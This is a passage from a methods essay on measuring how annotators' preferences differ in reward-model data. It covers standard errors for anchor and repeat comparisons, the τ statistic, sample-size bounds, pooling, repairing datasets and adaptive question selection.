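| Part | What it estimates | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random comparisons | Gap between two groups of 100 in how often they pick, say, the longer response | 0.9 if members of a group are alike, 1.7 if their own rates have a standard deviation of 10 points |
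| Anchors | Gap between the two groups on one anchor | 7.1 |
| Anchors | Gap between two individuals over all 25 anchors | 14 |
| Repeats | How often people change their answer | 1.0 |
| Abstain option | Share of people who abstain on one anchor | 2.8 |

The standard error for repeats is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 2,000), or 0.0097 (about 1 percentage point), if the 2,000 pairs are treated as independent. It rises to 1.2 points if the rate at which people change their answers varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 10 points. If that rate also varies as much from anchor to anchor, the standard error for comparisons in general is about 2.3 points, because the repeats cover only 25 comparisons.

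The assumed 25% may be optimistic. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people failed to repeat 26% of the choices they had called "much better" and 41% of those they had called "slightly better". These rates differ by only about 1.4 standard errors, but people would be expected to change their answers more often when a comparison is close.

Each anchor gets about 80 repeated pairs, so the standard error of τ is about 0.10 for one anchor, 0.04 for the five anchors on one feature, and 0.02 for all 25. The developer could therefore learn whether people persistently disagree more about caution than about length, but not which caution anchor divides them most. These figures apply only to the anchors. To estimate the average τ in the pool, the developer could give each random comparison to two people and take half of the repeats from those comparisons, which would give a standard error of about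 0.03.

When annotators can abstain, Saravanan and colleagues calculate τ slightly differently. They score choosing response 1 as 1, choosing response 2 as −1 and abstaining as 0. Then τ is the average product of a person's two scores minus the square of the average score. If the average product is 0.34 and the average score is 0.2, τ is 0.34 − 0.04 = 0.30.

People differ widely in how often they use such buttons. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of experts' aesthetic judgments, annotators' tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7% of comparisons. An abstention rate therefore partly reflects habit. Abstentions also reduce precision. If 20% of people abstain on an anchor, the standard error for the gap between the two groups rises from 7.1 to 7.9 points.

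The true gap between the groups on one anchor must be about 20 points for an 80% chance of detecting it. Averaging the five anchors on one feature reduces the standard error to between 3 and 4 points, which is low enough to detect moderate differences.

Individuals are much harder to compare. If people change their own answers 25% of the time, two people with identical preferences will choose differently on about 6 of the 25 anchors. Two people who disagree 40% of the time will differ on about 10. If the developer calls two people different only when they differ on at least 11 anchors, the rule wrongly flags 3% of pairs with identical preferences and misses 59% of pairs who disagree 40% of the time. With 200 annotators there are 19,900 pairs, so the rule would flag about 590 of them even if everyone had identical preferences.

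### Why the developer has to pool comparisons

A developer might want to decide separately for each comparison whether to average the choices, personalize the model or ask for more information. Saravanan and colleagues derive sample sizes that guarantee the right decision. The developer sets one threshold for τ and another for the no-preference share, α. Let Q be the number of comparisons, δ the acceptable chance of making any mistake, and Γ the margin, meaning that every comparison lies at least Γ from both thresholds. These numbers per comparison are then sufficient:

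repeated pairs = (32/Γ²) × ln(6Q/δ)

single forced choices = (128/Γ²) × ln(6Q/δ)

judgments with an abstain option = (2/Γ²) × ln(6Q/δ)

With a margin of 0.1, 50 comparisons and a 5% chance of error, the formulas give each comparison about 27,800 repeated pairs, 111,400 single choices and 1,740 judgments with an abstain option. That is 8.4 million judgments in total, or about 42,000 for each of the 200 annotators.

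The formulas greatly overstate the numbers needed. The proof relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which uses the range of the data, not their variance. It also requires each estimate to be within half the margin, which alone quadruples the numbers, although any error smaller than the full margin would still lead to the right decision. The proof allows for errors in the average direction as if opinion were nearly unanimous, which is when they affect τ most, and it adds up the worst-case chances of a mistake over all 50 comparisons. The single choices need not be collected separately, because the repeated pairs already contain them.

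A less cautious calculation uses the actual variance and a normal approximation. For an evenly split comparison with a τ of 0.25 and a threshold of 0.15, about 900 repeated pairs reduce the chance of misjudging τ to one in 1,000. The chance of misjudging any of 50 such comparisons is then at most 5%. That still requires 90,000 judgments, four and a half times the whole budget. In their simulation, Saravanan and colleagues used at most 64 repeated pairs per comparison, although their formula would require about 20,200. The formula requires more because it guarantees that every decision is right, while the simulation only needed most of them to be.

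A developer with a realistic budget therefore has to pool comparisons of the same kind and make one decision for each kind. This assumes that the comparisons in each group have similar values of τ. If one caution anchor has a τ of 0.8 and the other four have a τ of 0, the average of 0.16 doesn't describe any of them.

Pooling over comparisons still requires many annotators. The simplest estimate of τ is too low by up to 1/n, where n is the number of single choices per comparison. With 200 annotators the bias is at most 0.005, but with four it can reach 0.25. Saravanan and colleagues give a correction that removes this bias.

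### The order of analysis

Problems at one step can make later results meaningless, so the order matters.

1. **Check connectedness.** After removing abstentions and people who dropped out, the analyst checks that every annotator still shares anchors with others, and that every group does so within each language and topic.
2. **Compare the sets of comparisons.** Each group of 100 should have received similar random material. If half the pool is medical, the groups' shares of medical prompts should normally differ by less than two percentage points. A larger gap suggests that people skipped some material, and the analyst has to adjust for this before comparing choices.
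3. **Estimate wavering and abstention.** If two people disagree no more often than one person does with their own earlier answer, there is little reason to look for groups with different values.
4. **Test the anchors.** The analyst checks whether the groups' choices on the anchors fit a common scale, and interviews some annotators about the anchors that don't fit.
5. **Estimate group differences, then individual ones.** The random comparisons and the anchors should give compatible results. Personal weights fitted to someone's 65 random comparisons should also help predict that person's choices on the anchors.

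The analyst should write down the decision rules beforehand, because the choices at each step could favor the answer they want. Jha did this when comparing expert and crowd annotators. One rule was to stop and report a null result if the two groups ranked the models alike.

### Repairing existing datasets

If a dataset lacks overlap, the best remedy is to collect some. Annotator D judged only medical questions, and annotator E judged only political ones. If they stand for two groups of 100 people, each person could judge 20 of the other group's comparisons, for 4,000 new judgments. If individual rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, this would estimate how often the medical group picks the hedged political reply with a standard error of about 1.5 points. Everyone should also repeat a few of their old comparisons, because a difference between old and new judgments might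 otherwise only mean that people had changed their minds since the first round.

Researchers can sometimes re-recruit the original annotators even after a long time. Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 of PRISM's 1,500 participants after two years. The experiment took 52 minutes on average and paid £12 an hour, so participants' pay came to about £5,500 in total. People who return may be more conscientious than those who don't, which would make annotators look more consistent than they are.

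If the original annotators are unavailable, new people can judge both sets of comparisons. If they prefer hedged replies for medical questions and blunt replies for political ones, differences between the comparisons could explain why D's group and E's group chose differently. If they prefer hedged replies on both topics, E's group differs from them on politics, but the views of D's group on politics remain unknown.

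Some datasets have several annotators judge the same comparison but never have one annotator judge it twice. In MultiPref, Jha took the 2,885 comparisons on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. The experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these. Four people with identical preferences who each pick the better response 82% of the time would produce nearly the same figure, so it doesn't show that the groups differ. A better test, which needs no new data, is to count how often both experts are on the same side when the four annotators split two against two. Chance would put them together a third of the time, so a clearly higher share would show that the groups differ.

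Missing records can make such repairs harder. Annotators often receive items in batches, but *Who and What?* (2026) reports that none of the datasets it assessed records which batch an item belonged to, and that the batches can't always be reconstructed. Publishing annotator and batch identifiers takes almost no effort.

If the developer can't collect new judgments, they can report a range of conclusions. Suppose we want to know how often D and E would pick hedged replies on an even mix of medical and political questions. D picks them 73% of the time on medical questions, but we haven't seen D's political judgments, so that rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. D's overall rate is therefore between 36.5% and 86.5%. E's is between 13.5% and 63.5%, so D's rate could be anywhere from 27 points below E's to 73 points above it.

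Assuming a limit on how much a person's rate differs between topics narrows this range. If the limit is 20 points, D's rate is between 26 and 66 points above E's. D likes hedging more than E does as long as each person's rate differs by less than 46 points between topics. Readers can judge whether a difference of 46 points or more is plausible.

### Costs and objections

Anchors and repeats make up 35% of the judgments in this design. If the developer only wanted one average reward model, using those judgments for new comparisons instead would reduce the model's sampling error by about a fifth. The anchors and repeats would cost roughly $6,500 to $21,000, at two minutes per judgment and the $28 to $90 an hour that *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports.

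Anchors and repeats take up a smaller share of an annotator's work as the number of judgments grows. For someone who makes 1,000 judgments, 35 anchors and repeats are 3.5% of the total. In a project like HelpSteer3-Preference, where people made 20 to 30 judgments on average, 35 would be more than the average person's entire workload. In such a project, the developer could instead ask a random sample of a few hundred people to do extra work.

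Covering more items isn't always the best use of money. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) simulated tests that compare two models against human judgments. With some measures, adding ratings per item gave clearer results than adding items, but adding items worked better with a measure based on counting wins. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that the best number of raters per item in the DICES data rose from 40 to 100 when the analysis tracked raters across items. Both studies are about evaluating models, so their numbers don't apply directly to value differences.

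Another objection is that fixed prompts miss what people would really ask. To address this, Community Alignment includes annotators' own prompts as well as fixed ones. A developer could go further by adding annotators' prompts to the common pool and assigning them at random. The prompts would be realistic, and annotators' choices of topic would no longer determine what they judged.

This doesn't work for personal requests. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants compared pairs of replies to their own ChatGPT questions. One reply in each pair used details of the participant's life and the other didn't. Nobody else could judge the personal replies on a participant's behalf, but because every pair offered the same contrast, a developer could compare how often different people preferred the personal reply, even though they read different texts.

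Repeated comparisons may also bore or annoy annotators, who might then answer carelessly and make their views seem less stable than they are. Shorter sessions would help, as would telling annotators in advance that some comparisons will return. But that warning might encourage them to memorize their answers, so the delay between repeats still matters.

### Choosing shared comparisons adaptively

Some comparisons reveal much more than others about how people differ. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) uses this fact to learn a new user's tastes from a few questions. After each answer, the method updates the probability that the user resembles each earlier user, then picks the question expected to reduce the remaining uncertainty most.

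Suppose a new annotator is equally likely to be one of two types. On one comparison, the first type picks the hedged reply 73% of the time and the second type 27%. On another, the rates are 73% and 62%. The first comparison provides an expected 0.16 bits of information about the annotator's type, and the second provides 0.01 bits. A comparison on which both types split evenly provides none, although its outcome is the hardest to predict. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) similarly distinguishes asking about whatever is most uncertain from asking what reveals most about the pattern behind a person's preferences. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) instead picks the pair of responses for which its prediction could be furthest off.

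These methods suit personalization, but they can recreate the original problem. If each person's earlier answers determine their next question, people with different values will see different comparisons. A correct model can account for this, but raw choice rates will be misleading, and so may the results of a model that omits something important.

Methods that aim at a single reward function can also miss disagreement between annotators. Liu and colleagues describe designs that choose the comparison and the annotator together, based on how reliably each annotator's choices follow a shared reward. An annotator who follows that reward on half the comparisons and opposes it on the other half would seem almost completely unreliable, so the design would stop asking that person. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026) treats all respondents as one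 aggregate, so it doesn't look for differences between them.

Online deliberation platforms face a more similar problem. On Polis, participants propose ideas and vote on other people's, but there are too many ideas for anyone to vote on them all. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) calls the choice of which ideas to show next "opinion routing" and notes that the platform can choose what the routing should achieve. A developer could similarly send comparisons to the annotators whose answers would best connect separate parts of the data, as V-Dem does when it asks experts to also code countries that have few bridge coders.

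A developer can adapt the questions between waves of annotators rather than tailoring them to each person. In the first wave, a small random sample of annotators judges a few hundred candidate comparisons. The developer then picks 25 that seem to divide people, and everyone in the second wave judges all of them. A model could also help choose the candidates by predicting which items will divide people. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* recommends assigning more annotators to such items.

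Anchors chosen this way will show more disagreement than the pool as a whole, so the developer should include some randomly chosen anchors as a baseline. Some anchors will have looked divisive in the first wave only by chance, so the developer should estimate disagreement from the second wave alone.
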